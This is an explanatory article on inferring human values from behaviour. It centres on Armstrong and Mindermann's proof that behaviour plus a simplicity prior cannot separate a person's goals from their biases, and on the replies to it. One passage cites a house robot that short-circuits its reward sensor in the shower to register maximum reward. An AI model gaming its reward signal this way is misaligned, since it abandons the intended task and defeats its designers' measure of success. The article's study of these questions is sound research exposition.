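# Inferring human values from behaviour: people as arbitrary programs or as structured agents

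## Behaviour, goals and the step between them

Inferring human values from behaviour means working out what people want by watching what they do. Economists, psychologists and computer scientists have attempted it. It is hard because behaviour depends on both what people want and how skilled they are at getting it. A person who ends up somewhere may have wanted to be there or may have been trying to get somewhere else and made a mistake, and an observer who sees only the arrival has to decide which. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) proved that behaviour alone cannot show which explanation is right, and argued that favouring simple explanations does not help. Critics replied that people are not the abstract programs for which the proof holds.

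The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a person's subjective ranking of one thing above another. Economists once derived such rankings from how much pleasure each thing gave. Vilfredo Pareto objected that nobody could measure pleasure accurately, and argued that social scientists should make do with the ranking. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed to define preference by choice, without mentioning mental states. His definition removes the need to infer wants from behaviour, but it also leaves no room for mistakes, since a person who walks through the wrong door preferred that door by definition. Economists have largely not followed him. The dispute here is about preference in the ordinary mental sense, as something a person has and may act on well or badly.

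### Why not simply copy the person?

In behaviour cloning, a machine learns a person's *policy*, a full description of what they would do in every situation. In inverse reinforcement learning, it works back from the policy to a *reward function*, a numerical score for each action in each situation that represents what the person wants. This reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts from a reward function that a programmer supplies and searches for a policy that collects as much reward as possible. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025), a survey of the field, describes inverse reinforcement learning as a shift from reproducing an expert's behaviour to asking why the expert behaves that way.

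Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they wanted to find reward functions for two reasons: these might help to model how animals and people learn, and a machine could use one to learn to behave well in some domain. A reward function is usually much shorter than a policy. A driver's policy covers every combination of road, traffic and weather, while the reward behind it may be only a few weights on speed and safety. The Gradient's introduction *Learning from humans*, which uses the driving example, quotes Ng and Russell's description of the reward function as "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". It transfers because the goal of arriving safely still makes sense on roads the driver has never seen.

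A further reason, which matters more for human values, is that a perfect copy of a person repeats the person's mistakes. A machine could pursue the person's goal better than the person does, but only if it first separated the goal from the mistakes.

Even the standard version of the problem has no unique answer. Ng and Russell assumed that the observed behaviour was optimal, but several reward functions can make the same policy optimal, which is why the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) calls the problem ill-posed. A reward of zero for everything makes every policy optimal. Algorithms differ in how they choose among the possible reward functions; one of Ng and Russell's proposals was to require the observed policy to earn more total reward than any alternative by a margin. This ambiguity is fairly mild, because an observer who knows that a person chooses optimally also knows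 that nothing the person passes over scores higher than what they take. Anyone who studies real people must give up the assumption of optimality, which creates a second, more serious ambiguity. Armstrong and Mindermann stress that this one, unlike the first, does not go away when the observer watches the same person in more environments.

### Two doors

Suppose a person chooses between two doors with accurate signs, one leading to a warm room and the other to an electric shock. The person chooses the warm room every time. Let R be the reward function that assigns +1 to the warm room and −1 to the shock.

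A *planner*, p, is the process that turns a reward function R into a policy, p(R), and it includes all the person's skill and bias. A *planner-reward pair*, (p, R), is one way of splitting a policy into a planner and a reward function. The pair is *compatible* when p(R) equals the policy that the observer sees. The two-door example has at least three compatible pairs. The last column of the table gives the *regret* for each, which is the reward the person loses by following their policy instead of the best one.

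| Reading of the person | Score for warm room | Score for shock | What the planner does | Regret per choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants warmth and plans well | +1 | −1 | Takes the highest-scoring door | 0 |
| Wants shocks and reliably does the worst by that aim | −1 | +1 | Takes the lowest-scoring door | 2 |
| Has a reflex and wants nothing | 0 | 0 | Ignores the scores and takes the warm room | 0 |

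The shock-seeker in the middle row is the *negated pair*, (−p, −R). The planner −p flips the sign of its reward function and then applies p, so −p(R) = p(−R). When that reward function is −R, the two flips cancel and the result is the original policy, p(R).

More tests do not help distinguish the two explanations. A person might accept a payment worth +3 to go through the shock door. If they want warmth and money, the shock with the payment is worth +2, more than the warm room's +1. If they want shocks and hate money, the same option is worth −2, less than the warm room's −1, and a planner that always picks the worst option will take it.

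The readings would lead an assistant to act very differently. A capable assistant that accepted the negated pair would steer the person into the shock, and the person would lose 2 on the score R at every visit. An assistant that interpreted the behaviour as only a reflex would have no reason to open either door.

Real people also make mistakes. Suppose the person misreads a sign one morning and gets the shock. Most observers would conclude that they still wanted warmth and made an error. That is the *intended pair*, the split that people would accept as a fair account of someone's goals and biases. An observer could also decide that the person never errs and wanted a shock that morning. This is a *degenerate pair*, a trivial split of the policy. The reflex with no reward at all is another. Armstrong's 2019 post *Practical consequences of impossibility of value learning* lists three such accounts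 among the simplest explanations of human behaviour: that people are always fully rational, that they are always fully anti-rational, and that they have no preferences.

When several hypotheses fit the evidence equally well, scientists often take the simplest. A *simplicity prior* formalises this habit by giving more initial probability to hypotheses with shorter descriptions. The usual theoretical measure of length is *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program, in a chosen language, that outputs a given object. Two minus signs add very little to a program, which is roughly why a simplicity prior cannot separate the intended pair from its negation. Separating them requires a *normative assumption*, a premise about what people want or how rational they are that observation of behaviour alone cannot supply. For example, an observer who assumes that people are mostly good at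 avoiding what they dislike can rule out the shock-seeker.

### A reversed planner and a reversed feeling

The negated pair is easy to confuse with a change in *valence*, the felt goodness or badness of a mental state. In the negated pair, the shock-seeker wants shocks and always fails to get one, and how the warm room feels is not part of the description. A creature with changed valence could want the warm room, look for it efficiently and get it, yet find the warmth as horrible as a person finds an electric shock. Its planner would still work, and its goal would still be what it appears to be.

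The shock-seeker has a reversed planner and a reversed goal, while the creature that hates its warm room has a reversed feeling, but both walk through the same door. People tend to confuse the two cases because they mostly enjoy getting what they want, so they read "wants shocks" as "finds shocks pleasant". Using the reward function to record valence, or how good or bad things feel, causes the same confusion. The creature that competently heads for a room it will hate then gets the lowest possible score, and its good search looks like a perfectly bad planner. The reward function should therefore record only what the creature wants, and feelings should be treated separately.

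Both ideas came up in the comments under *Practical consequences of impossibility of value learning*. One commenter worried that "we might be accidentally avoiding misery, while trying to avoid its opposite". That describes a reversed planner, which aims for misery but fails to achieve it. Veedrac, a pseudonymous LessWrong user, had asked in the same thread why a species could not evolve to maximise its own negative emotional states, which would be a reversed feeling. Different evidence bears on each. Ruling out a reversed planner requires an argument about competence, or about what a brain that always fails would have to look like inside. To rule out a reversed feeling, someone would have to explain why feelings line up with what creatures pursue, and evolution is the obvious place to look for an explanation. An argument that rules out one possibility may not rule out the other.

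### How the dispute began

Armstrong published *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* in 2017, while working at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre in Oxford. His opening example was a machine that could press two buttons, with a third that only an outsider could press. The machine presses its first button until the outsider intervenes, then presses its second until the next intervention, when it switches back. It may want the first button pressed, in which case the outsider's button is a kind of coercive brain surgery. It may want the second pressed, in which case the outsider is freeing it from annoying social obligations. Or each intervention may change what gives it pleasure. Even someone who knows the machine's entire program cannot tell which interpretation is right. Armstrong's point was that people, too, are physical things that others can override or alter,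 so even a very sensible person will not count as fully rational in every circumstance.

Early commenters doubted that the example had much to do with people. One thought it more plausible to say that a thermostat has goals than that Armstrong's machine does. Another asked what a retractable pen's values would be, and suggested that the framework did not apply. Armstrong replied that the machine was an example, not a proof.

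He and Sören Mindermann published the proof, first as a preprint and then in 2018 at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. According to the Future of Humanity Institute's plain-language summary, a learner that allows for any values and any biases cannot find a unique pairing of the two, and a learner that favours simple hypotheses will come to favour simple, incorrect ones. Armstrong's 2017 post, *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, was later republished in a series on value learning on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. There, the AI researcher Rohin Shah wrote in his summary that a machine could not learn a person's biases and rewards at the same time "without more assumptions."

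In his 2019 post, Armstrong tried to show that this mattered in practice. He used the example of a company that wants to filter out clickbait, meaning links that people are likely to click on but would not really want to see. That definition already contains a judgement about what people want, so the programmers who label the examples build their own assumptions into the filter, even if they don't notice. Veedrac replied that the proof was about symbols. Flipping two signs in a formula adds almost no complexity, but in Veedrac's view it does not follow that a physical person who aims at a bad outcome and always misses is as simple as one who aims at a good outcome and achieves it.

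Armstrong responded in August 2019 with *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*. He argued that crediting someone with a preference means adopting an interpretation of them, and that the interpretation feels like plain fact because evolution gave all humans much the same machinery for empathy. Veedrac disagreed, arguing that a preference for a happy life over a life of pure agony is real, and that anyone who denies that a person has it is wrong about the world.

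### Two models of a person

The two models differ in what the learner assumes about the person it observes. The *arbitrary-program model* treats a person as a program drawn from all possible programs, with shorter programs more likely. The learner starts with no other information, not even the concepts of hunger, pain or parents. The *structured-agent model* treats a person as having known kinds of parts, such as goals, beliefs and feelings, or a known origin, such as an evolutionary history. The learner looks for a split of the behaviour that makes sense for that kind of agent.

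Veedrac accused Armstrong of relying on the arbitrary-program model. A computer that treats people as "arbitrary, randomly sampled programs" will of course struggle to tell what they want from the opposite, Veedrac wrote, but people are neither arbitrary nor independent of one another. This is slightly inaccurate about the 2018 paper. Armstrong and Mindermann suppose that the learner already knows the person's whole policy, and they apply the simplicity prior to the ways of splitting it rather than sampling people at random. But Veedrac was right to notice that their prior contains nothing about what people are made of or where they came from.

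Armstrong can accept that people have this structure. In his 2017 post, he even allows that an observer might learn more from a brain's wiring than from behaviour, though only with extra assumptions. Veedrac thought that good and bad mental states differ in themselves, so a computer that could understand what unhappiness is like would not have to assume anyone's preferences. They disagree about whether a learner that studied people closely enough could find out which states are good, or whether somebody would have to tell it.

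## Why behaviour and simplicity cannot tell a goal from its opposite

Armstrong and Mindermann assume the learner knows the person's whole policy and how the environment responds to every action, so any remaining ambiguity cannot come from a lack of data.

The environment consists of a list of states, a finite set of actions, and the probability of reaching each next state from the current one. Rewards range from −1 to +1, the policy involves no randomness, and any function from reward functions to policies counts as a planner. The proofs depend on this definition of a planner being broad enough to include planners that no human brain could plausibly carry out.

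### Any reward fits any policy

By Theorem 1, for every policy π and every reward function R, some planner p satisfies p(R) = π. One such planner outputs π whatever reward function it receives. Someone who always walks into the warm room could therefore want warmth, or shocks, or to be near a particular door handle.

Behaviour restricts the planner slightly more than it restricts the reward. If someone has gone through the right-hand door, they cannot have a planner that always chooses the left. But any planner that can produce the observed policy from at least one reward function remains possible, including the perfectly rational planner, the perfectly irrational one and many in between.

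Armstrong and Mindermann present this as a case of David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without an extra premise. The comparison is loose, because what a person wants is arguably just another fact about them. Their probabilistic version of the point does not depend on it. To judge a possible goal R, a Bayesian learner needs to know how probable the observed policy would be if R were the goal:

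P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) P(p), summed over all planners p.

The right-hand side contains P(p), the probability of each planner before any observation. The learner cannot compute the left-hand side without those probabilities. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, likewise state that any algorithm that infers rewards must have a model of how behaviour depends on them, and that for people the true relationship is very complex.

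### Why more environments do not help

The ambiguity that Ng and Russell described in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* arises even for agents who choose optimally. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that most of this ambiguity is either harmless or can be resolved.

The harmless part of the ambiguity concerns the units of reward. Suppose four states carry rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4. Subtracting 1 from each and dividing by 3 gives 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and an optimal agent behaves identically under both sets of rewards in every possible environment. Amin and Singh prove that the same holds when any reward function R is replaced by αR + c, where α is a positive number and c is a constant. They compare this change to counting in cents instead of dollars.

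Some of the ambiguity arises from seeing too little of an agent's behaviour, and observing the agent in more environments can remove it. Imagine an agent in a maze that always takes the shortest path to a square x. It may care only about x, or it may also care about another square, y, and pass through y whenever that adds no steps. An experimenter can find out by moving the walls. If the agent settles for y when x is at least eleven steps away and y at most four, then y has value for it, and the distances indicate how much. Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter who could arrange the environment at will could recover the whole reward function, up to units. The experimenter first offers choices between pairs of states to find the best and worst. For every other state, the agent then chooses between staying there and taking a gamble between the best and the worst, while the experimenter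 adjusts the odds until the agent switches. The number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of d/ε, where d is the number of states and ε the error allowed. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch later proved that if an agent's choices are random in a known way, watching it in sufficiently different environments recovers its reward up to a constant.

Multiplying a reward function by −1 is not a change of units, because α has to be positive. If the observer knows that the agent is optimal, a single choice between two doors rules out the negated reward. If the planner is unknown, the negated reward is possible again. For example, Amin and Singh's experiments could be run on the shock-seeker who always does the worst by their own aim. Between two states, this person takes the one they like less, which is the one a warmth-seeker would like more, and they accept a gamble exactly when a warmth-seeker would.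 The experimenter would therefore infer, to any desired precision, the opposite of the person's real goal.

Even with an optimal agent, no experiment can rule out a reward that is zero, or any other constant, for everything. Amin and Singh therefore define an algorithm as successful if it identifies every reward function that is not constant, and they allow it any answer for an agent that wants nothing. This is sensible in practice, but it assumes that the agent wants something, which the experiments did not establish.

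### How much a learner can lose

Armstrong and Mindermann give a bound on the losses of an assistant that has to act without knowing which reward function is right. The bound comes from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017), which studies machines whose reward signal may be faulty. In one of its examples, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and registers the maximum reward. The robot might conclude that the shower reading is a malfunction and bake cakes instead. But if any malfunction is possible, the reading for baking cakes could be the faulty one.

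The proof compares each reward function with its opposite. For a given reward function R, let M be the most total reward that any policy can collect and m the least. Suppose the assistant's policy collects V. If R is the person's real reward function, the regret is M − V. If the real one is −R, the same policy collects −V, the best possible total is −m, and the regret is V − m. These two regrets add up to M − m whatever the assistant does, so at least one is at least (M − m)/2. For the R with the largest M − m, that difference is the greatest regret any policy could have under any reward function, so the assistant's regret could be at least half the maximum.

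At the two doors, M is 1 and m is −1. An assistant that opens the warm door with probability q has an expected regret of 2 − 2q if the person wants warmth, and 2q if the person wants shocks. Tossing a coin gives a regret of 1 in both cases, half of the maximum of 2, and no other q has a lower worst-case regret. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) contains a similar example with two states and two reward functions, each valuing only one state. The agent's best worst-case strategy is to alternate between the states, which loses half the attainable value whichever reward function is correct.

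In Everitt and colleagues' proof, rewards run from 0 to 1, so the opposite of R is 1 − R, which they pair with a fault that flips its input before acting on it. If the fault is treated as a planner, this is the negated pair. For this reason, one of the three NeurIPS reviewers of Armstrong and Mindermann's submission objected that the regret theorem was hardly new, and advised them to put more emphasis on simplicity. The reviewer was right about the theorem, and the published paper credits Everitt and colleagues with it.

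The bound concerns the worst case over every conceivable reward function, however improbable, so it is also less alarming than it may sound. Everitt and colleagues call their result unsurprising, because if the signal can be faulty in any way, it has no connection with the truth. The usual remedy for such theorems is a prior that makes some hypotheses much less likely than others. Simplicity is an attractive choice because it requires no knowledge of people. Armstrong and Mindermann's paper is original in arguing that a simplicity prior fails here.

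### Five accounts of the same mistake

In a variant of the doors example, the signs are sometimes smudged. The person takes the warm room when the sign is clean, but misreads a smudged sign and gets the shock. The intended pair (p, R) assigns +1 to the warm room and −1 to the shock in both cases, and its planner picks the better door when the sign is clean and the worse one when it is smudged.

The paper constructs three degenerate pairs that fit any policy π:

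- The *indifferent pair*, (p_π, 0), combines a reward of zero everywhere with a planner that outputs π regardless. This is the reflex.
- The *greedy pair*, (p_g, R_π), uses a reward function R_π that gives 1 to whatever action the policy takes and 0 to every other action. The greedy planner p_g takes the action with the highest immediate reward. On this account the person always does exactly what they want.
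- The *anti-greedy pair*, (−p_g, −R_π), reverses both parts of the greedy pair. The person's only wish is to do something other than what they do, and they never manage it.

The table shows that all of these, and the negated pair, reproduce the behaviour. It lists the score for the warm room first, then the score for the shock.

| Pair | Scores, clean sign | Scores, smudged sign | Door the planner takes | Regret, clean | Regret, smudged |
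|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended (p, R) | +1, −1 | +1, −1 | Highest score if clean, lowest if smudged | 0 | 2 |
| Negated (−p, −R) | −1, +1 | −1, +1 | Lowest score if clean, highest if smudged | 2 | 0 |
| Indifferent (p_π, 0) | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | Warm if clean, shock if smudged | 0 | 0 |
| Greedy (p_g, R_π) | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | Highest score | 0 | 0 |
| Anti-greedy (−p_g, −R_π) | −1, 0 | 0, −1 | Lowest score | 1 | 1 |

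The pair in every row leads to the warm room when the sign is clean and to the shock when it is smudged. In the negated pair, the two negations cancel, −p(−R) = p(R), whether the planner p is perfect or full of human biases. The rows differ in their regret columns. Under the intended pair, the person's only mistake comes on the morning of the smudged sign, which under the negated pair is the only time they get what they want.

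### How much longer is the opposite?

A simplicity prior could still separate these pairs if some took much longer to describe than others. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that none do, by showing how to build each rival from any compatible pair using six *basic operations*.

| Operation | Starts from | Produces |
|---|---|---|
| f1 | A planner p | The pair (p, 0) |
| f2 | A reward function R | The pair (p_g, R) |
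| f3 | A pair (p, R) | The policy p(R) |
| f4 | A pair (p, R) | The negated pair (−p, −R) |
| f5 | A policy π | The indifferent planner p_π |
| f6 | A policy π | The reward function R_π |

All six are short programs in ordinary programming languages. Finding the highest-scoring action, for example, takes a loop over the actions, a comparison, and a variable to store the best action so far. From a description of any compatible pair, one can apply f3 to get the policy, then f5 and f1 to get the indifferent pair. Applying f3, f6 and f2 instead gives the greedy pair, and applying f4 to that gives the anti-greedy pair. Applying f4 alone to the original pair gives its negation.

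Let K(p, R) be the Kolmogorov complexity, in bits, of the pair (p, R) in some language. Armstrong and Mindermann call a language *c-reasonable* if each of these four conversions adds at most c bits to the complexity of any pair. They call two pairs comparable if their complexities differ by at most c bits.

Proposition 7 is that, in a c-reasonable language, the three degenerate pairs are among the simplest pairs compatible with the policy. This holds because converting the simplest compatible pair into the indifferent pair adds at most c bits, so the indifferent pair is within c bits of the minimum. The same argument works for the greedy and anti-greedy pairs.

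By Proposition 8, a compatible pair and its negation are always comparable in length. Negating (p, R) adds at most c bits, and negating the result, which gives back (p, R), also adds at most c bits. So neither pair can be more than c bits longer than the other.

Proposition 7 shows that the degenerate pairs have close to the lowest possible complexity, but it doesn't establish how complex the intended pair is. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the intended pair is much more complex. Proposition 8 doesn't depend on this conjecture, because even if the intended pair were the simplest of all, its exact opposite would be at most c bits more complex.

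Another NeurIPS reviewer complained that the paper contained no experiment with people and made "strong claims but with very little actual facts". The description is fair, but an experiment could not have tested the propositions, which hold for the policy of a person, a thermostat or a chess program. The complaint is stronger against applying the propositions to people, because the proof uses nothing psychologists know about how people plan.

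### The choice of language

Kolmogorov complexity depends on the description language. Armstrong and Mindermann note that one could design a language in which the single character "0" stands for the intended pair and every other pair takes an enormously long description, making the intended pair by far the simplest. An object's complexities in any two languages differ by at most a fixed constant, the length of a translator between the languages, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. What makes a language reasonable is a long-standing open problem, and Armstrong and Mindermann answer that c should be a number "that we feel is intuitively low enough".

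In most uses of a simplicity prior, a badly chosen language does little damage. Suppose it gives a false theory of the weather an advantage of 100 bits. Each wrong forecast lowers the theory's probability, and enough of them erase the advantage. But compatible pairs never make a wrong forecast about the person, so any advantage the language gives one of them at the start is permanent.

A designer could choose a language that favours the right pair, for example by assigning "0" to it, but would already have to know which pair that is. That knowledge would be a normative assumption built into the notation. A subtler language might have short words for hunger, pain and regret, but this would also give the learner information about people before it began learning.

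The reviewer who had objected to the regret theorem also asked for an upper limit on a constant in the draft, which had to satisfy several inequalities at once but could be any size. Armstrong and Mindermann's published version is tidier, since it makes this constant, c, part of the definition of a reasonable language, but it still gives no figure. The word "comparable" therefore covers a wide range. Ten bits is little more than one typed character in an ordinary text file, and a program that negates a planner and a reward function would probably need more than that.

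### Priors that count computing time

A prior that penalised slow programs as well as long ones might rule out some of these rivals. The greedy planner, for example, is short but slow. To find the highest-scoring action under R_π, it has to check whether the policy would take each action, and each check runs the entire policy. With ten available actions, it runs the policy ten times.

The paper's Appendix A considers two such priors. Kt adds the logarithm of the running time to the length of the program, so a tenfold slowdown adds only about 3.3 bits if the logarithm is to base 2. KT adds the running time itself. If the policy takes a million steps, the same slowdown adds nine million to the greedy pair's total, a far larger penalty.

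The indifferent pair avoids both penalties because its planner ignores the reward function and runs the policy once. To remove the slowdown in the greedy pair, Armstrong and Mindermann let the planner read the reward function's source code instead of only querying it for scores. The code for R_π runs the policy, compares its action with the proposed one, and returns 1 or 0. A slightly longer greedy planner can check for code of this form and, on finding it, run the policy once and output the action, which gives the same answers as before. The same change works for the anti-greedy pair.

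The appendix does not discuss the general negated pair separately, but the same device covers it. Flipping signs at every step of a long calculation could take many extra operations. But if −p can read the code of the reward function it receives, it can detect a minus sign in front, remove it and run p on the rest. This adds only one check at the start.

Armstrong and Mindermann also reject some other repairs. Limiting only the reward function's complexity does not help, because the indifferent pair has the simplest reward possible. Limiting only the planner's complexity does not help either, because the greedy planner is a few lines of code. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex excludes all three degenerate pairs, but a rival can meet this requirement by using some simple rule to divide situations into two groups, then treating the person as a reflex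 in one group and as perfectly greedy in the other. The negated pair also meets the requirement whenever the intended pair does, since a minus sign adds almost no complexity to the planner or the reward function. They remark that most proposals of this kind were made to get around the theorem and were not based on a principled account of planners and rewards.

### What a Bayesian learner would do

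A Bayesian updates the odds between two hypotheses by multiplying them by the ratio of the evidence's probability under one to its probability under the other. Everything the person does has probability 1 under both (p, R) and (−p, −R), so the ratio is 1 and the odds stay the same however much behaviour is observed.

If a simplicity prior gives each pair a probability proportional to 2 to the power of minus its complexity, then the prior odds in favour of (p, R) over (−p, −R) are 2^(K(−p, −R) − K(p, R)). By Proposition 8, the exponent lies between −c and c, so the odds lie between 2^−c and 2^c. With c = 10, they are at most 1,024 to 1 in either direction.

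Proposition 8 limits how strongly a simplicity prior can prefer a goal or its opposite, but not which one it prefers. This does not show that the prior is neutral, since odds of 1,024 to 1 are far from even. If the shortest description of the negated pair is the original with two minus signs, the prior will favour the original. If the language has words of equal length for "highest" and "lowest", and +1 and −1 take equal space to write, the preference may be close to zero. In either case, the preference reflects the notation. A warmth-seeker who succeeds and a shock-seeker who always fails have the same policy, so the learner would give the same odds for both and be wrong about one.

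How much does the size of the lean matter? Suppose for now that these two pairs are the only candidates, and the learner puts weight w on R and 1 − w on −R. An assistant that maximises expected reward then maximises

wR + (1 − w)(−R) = (2w − 1)R.

At w = 1/2 this is zero for every action, so the assistant has no reason to prefer the warm door to the other. At w = 0.51 it maximises 0.02R, which is R in smaller units, so it behaves exactly as if it were certain of R. At w = 0.49 it maximises −0.02R and leads the person into the shock every time, as it would if it were certain of −R. A very small change in w around 1/2 is therefore enough to determine which of the two goals the assistant pursues.

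This sharp threshold depends on the assistant's decision rule. If opening a door reduces the reward by 0.1, the assistant stays still until 2w − 1 exceeds 0.1, that is, until w exceeds 0.55. An assistant that minimises its worst-case regret ignores w as long as both pairs remain possible, so it tosses its coin even at odds of 1,024 to 1. The calculation also assumes that R and −R use the same units. The choice of units does not matter when the learner is sure of one reward function, but it does when the learner averages several. Writing the original goal as R/10 and the opposite as −R would give the opposite ten times the influence.

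The same arithmetic applies to all compatible pairs. The operation f4 matches each pair with a partner that has the opposite reward, so if the prior gave partners equal weight, all the rewards would cancel and the assistant would be indifferent to everything. If the prior is uneven, the degenerate pairs differ in their effects on the assistant's choice. The indifferent pair has none, because it adds zero to every option, but the greedy pair does have an effect, because R_π rewards whatever the person would have done. Let a be the weight on R minus the weight on −R, and b the weight on R_π minus the weight on −R_π. At the smudged sign, the warm room is worth a and the shock is worth b − a. If b is more than twice a, the assistant chooses the shock, repeating the person's mistake.

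In physics, it causes no practical trouble when two theories make the same predictions. The post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up to the 2018 paper, imagines a theory in which tiny invisible angels push particles around exactly as general relativity predicts. No experiment can change the relative odds of the two theories, but nobody needs to choose between them, because an engineer can calculate an orbit equally well from either. The choice does matter for an assistant, because two accounts of a person can predict the same behaviour but differ on what would be good for that person, and the assistant has to act on one of them.

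### Two bits, and what they leave behind

Forbidding the three degenerate pairs and the reversed sign by name would not be enough to single out the intended pair. Armstrong has conceded that two bits of information would rule out the degenerate pairs, but he argues that other pairs, almost as degenerate, would fit the new information too. Ruling those out takes more information, and anyone who adds enough of it has more or less written out the intended pair by hand.

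Near-copies are easy to produce. The pair that treats the person as a reflex in some situations and as greedy in others is one example, and each simple way of dividing up the situations gives another. The fully negated pair has near-copies too. A learner who is told that the person does not want the opposite of R can still believe that the person wants the opposite of R on Sundays and has a planner that fails on Sundays. In this pair, the reward function is flipped on Sundays only, and the planner undoes the flip before it does anything else. The two changes cancel, as in the full negation, so the behaviour stays the same.

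A commenter under *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* gave a more realistic example of a local reversal. An assistant should be able to learn that some people who drink coffee every morning would prefer to drink less and are in some sense failing to. The same reasoning could lead it to conclude that people want heroin, since those who try it act as if they want more, and that everyone who has never tried it is making a mistake. Both inferences treat some behaviour as an error, and behaviour alone does not show which inference is sound.

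A simplicity prior does penalise these partial reversals. If "on Sundays" takes twenty bits to write down, the reversed-on-Sundays pair has a prior probability about a million times lower than it would if the phrase added no length. A learner that had the overall sign right would mostly ignore that pair, provided that the intended pair was itself one of the shortest. The near-copies of the degenerate pairs are harder to dismiss because their descriptions are within a few bits of the shortest possible. If the intended pair is much longer than that, a simplicity prior will rank them above it.

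## Whether the shortest description of a person contains their real goals

The degenerate pairs are provably close in length to the shortest pairs that fit a policy. A simplicity prior favours them strongly over the intended pair only if the intended pair is much longer, and nobody has proved that it is. Conjecture 9 of the 2018 paper is that, for a human policy and a reasonable language, the intended pair is not close in length to the shortest compatible pair. If the conjecture is false, a simplicity prior might recover most of what a person wants, though it could still get the sign of the reward wrong.

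The case for the conjecture is informal. Human bias is complicated. Psychologists have recorded hundreds of biases, and people also forget things, plan only a little way ahead and hold false beliefs. Deciding what counts as a bias involves many choices that could have gone another way. People who have just seen a high number tend to offer more for an unrelated item, which psychologists class as a bias called anchoring. People also pay more for chocolate that tastes better, which nobody calls a bias. Armstrong used this contrast to argue that the intended pair contains information about which patterns are mistakes, as well as the patterns themselves. The conjecture is also supported by the fact that philosophers and economists have tried for years, without success, to find a simple rule that turns behaviour into goals and biases.

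### An attempt at a proof

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy*, an early draft of the paper, tried to make the claim a theorem. They defined a function B that compares the immediate reward of the person's action in each situation s with the best immediate reward available there:

B(s) = R(s, π(s)) − max R(s, a), with the maximum taken over all actions a.

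For the person who misreads smudged signs, the intended pair gives B = 0 when the sign is clean and B = −2 when it is smudged. In every situation, the indifferent and greedy pairs give 0 and the anti-greedy pair gives −1. A real person's B under the intended pair would be a huge, irregular table. Even a perfect planner would have some negative entries, because saving for a house, for example, means giving up immediate rewards.

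A short program can take any planner-reward pair and calculate both the policy and B. The intended pair therefore can't be much shorter than the shortest program that outputs both. The degenerate pairs are at most 4C bits longer than the shortest program for the policy alone, where the constant C bounds the number of bits needed for several simple conversions. So if adding B to the output takes more than 5C extra bits, the intended pair must be longer than all three degenerate pairs.

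The proof is valid, but it assumes the condition about 5C bits. A reviewer of Armstrong and Mindermann's submission called this assumption strong and unjustified, and suspected that they had picked the number 5 to make the proof work. The reviewer later found their explanation convincing, but Armstrong and Mindermann still published the claim as a conjecture.

The draft does show that the dispute is about how many more bits someone would need to work out B if they already had the shortest program for a person's policy. The conjecture is true if they would need thousands, but this argument for it fails if they would need close to zero.

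### Kokotajlo's reply

In a 2019 critique on LessWrong, Daniel Kokotajlo agreed that the degenerate pairs are only slightly longer than the shortest way to generate the policy. But he saw no good reason to believe that the intended pair is longer than the degenerate pairs.

His alternative, which he named the *Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis*, is that the intended pair happens to be the shortest way to generate the policy. If so, the shortest program for a person's behaviour runs their planner on their reward function. Every degenerate pair contains the policy, so the shortest version of each one would contain that program. The indifferent pair, for example, would be "run p on R, and output the result whatever reward function is given". This is (p, R) with an extra instruction, so a learner that tried hypotheses in order of length would reach (p, R) first.

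Kokotajlo did not claim that the hypothesis was true, and said he suspected it was false. His complaint was that the arguments in the paper barely count against it. He took them in turn:

- Human goals and biases are complicated, but so is human behaviour, which comes from a huge, messy neural network in a very varied environment. The conjecture needs the intended pair to be longer than the shortest alternative, and showing that the pair is long is at best half of that argument.
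- The intended pair contains more information than the policy, but so does every other way of generating the policy, including the shortest. Having more information in this sense does not make something longer to describe.
- Nobody has found a simple rule for separating goals from biases, but nobody has found a complete set of physical laws either, and most people don't conclude that simplicity is a bad guide to physics.

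The lengths in the table are invented. In this example, the shortest program for the policy is a million bits long, negating a pair adds 10 bits, and building the indifferent or greedy pair from the policy adds 20.

| Pair | Length if Kokotajlo's hypothesis is true | Length if B needs 5,000 extra bits |
|---|---|---|
| Intended | 1,000,000 | 1,005,000 |
| Negated | 1,000,010 | 1,005,010 |
| Indifferent | 1,000,020 | 1,000,020 |
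| Greedy | 1,000,020 | 1,000,020 |
| Anti-greedy | 1,000,030 | 1,000,030 |

In the middle column, a simplicity prior favours the intended pair over the greedy pair by about a million to one. In the last column, it favours the greedy pair by 2^4,980 to one, even though the intended pair is only half a percent longer. A learner with that prior would treat all the person's mistakes as things they wanted to do. The odds depend on the absolute difference in bits, so the intended pair could be nearly the shortest and still have almost no probability.

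### The table of biases

Armstrong's reply to Kokotajlo in the comments focused on B. The intended pair can generate both the policy and a complicated table of biases, so its description must be long enough to produce both. The degenerate pairs only have to produce the policy and a trivial table of all zeros or all minus ones.

He compared this to compressed files. Suppose two files are compressed as far as possible. The first unpacks into a picture and a small blank image, and the second unpacks into the same picture and a large, detailed image. If the detailed image is at least partly independent of the picture, the second file has to be bigger. The picture stands for the policy and the detailed image for the biases.

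Kokotajlo objected that this argument assumes its conclusion. If his hypothesis is true, the biases are not independent of the policy, because the shortest program for the policy already contains the planner and the reward function, and a few more lines would make it print the biases too.

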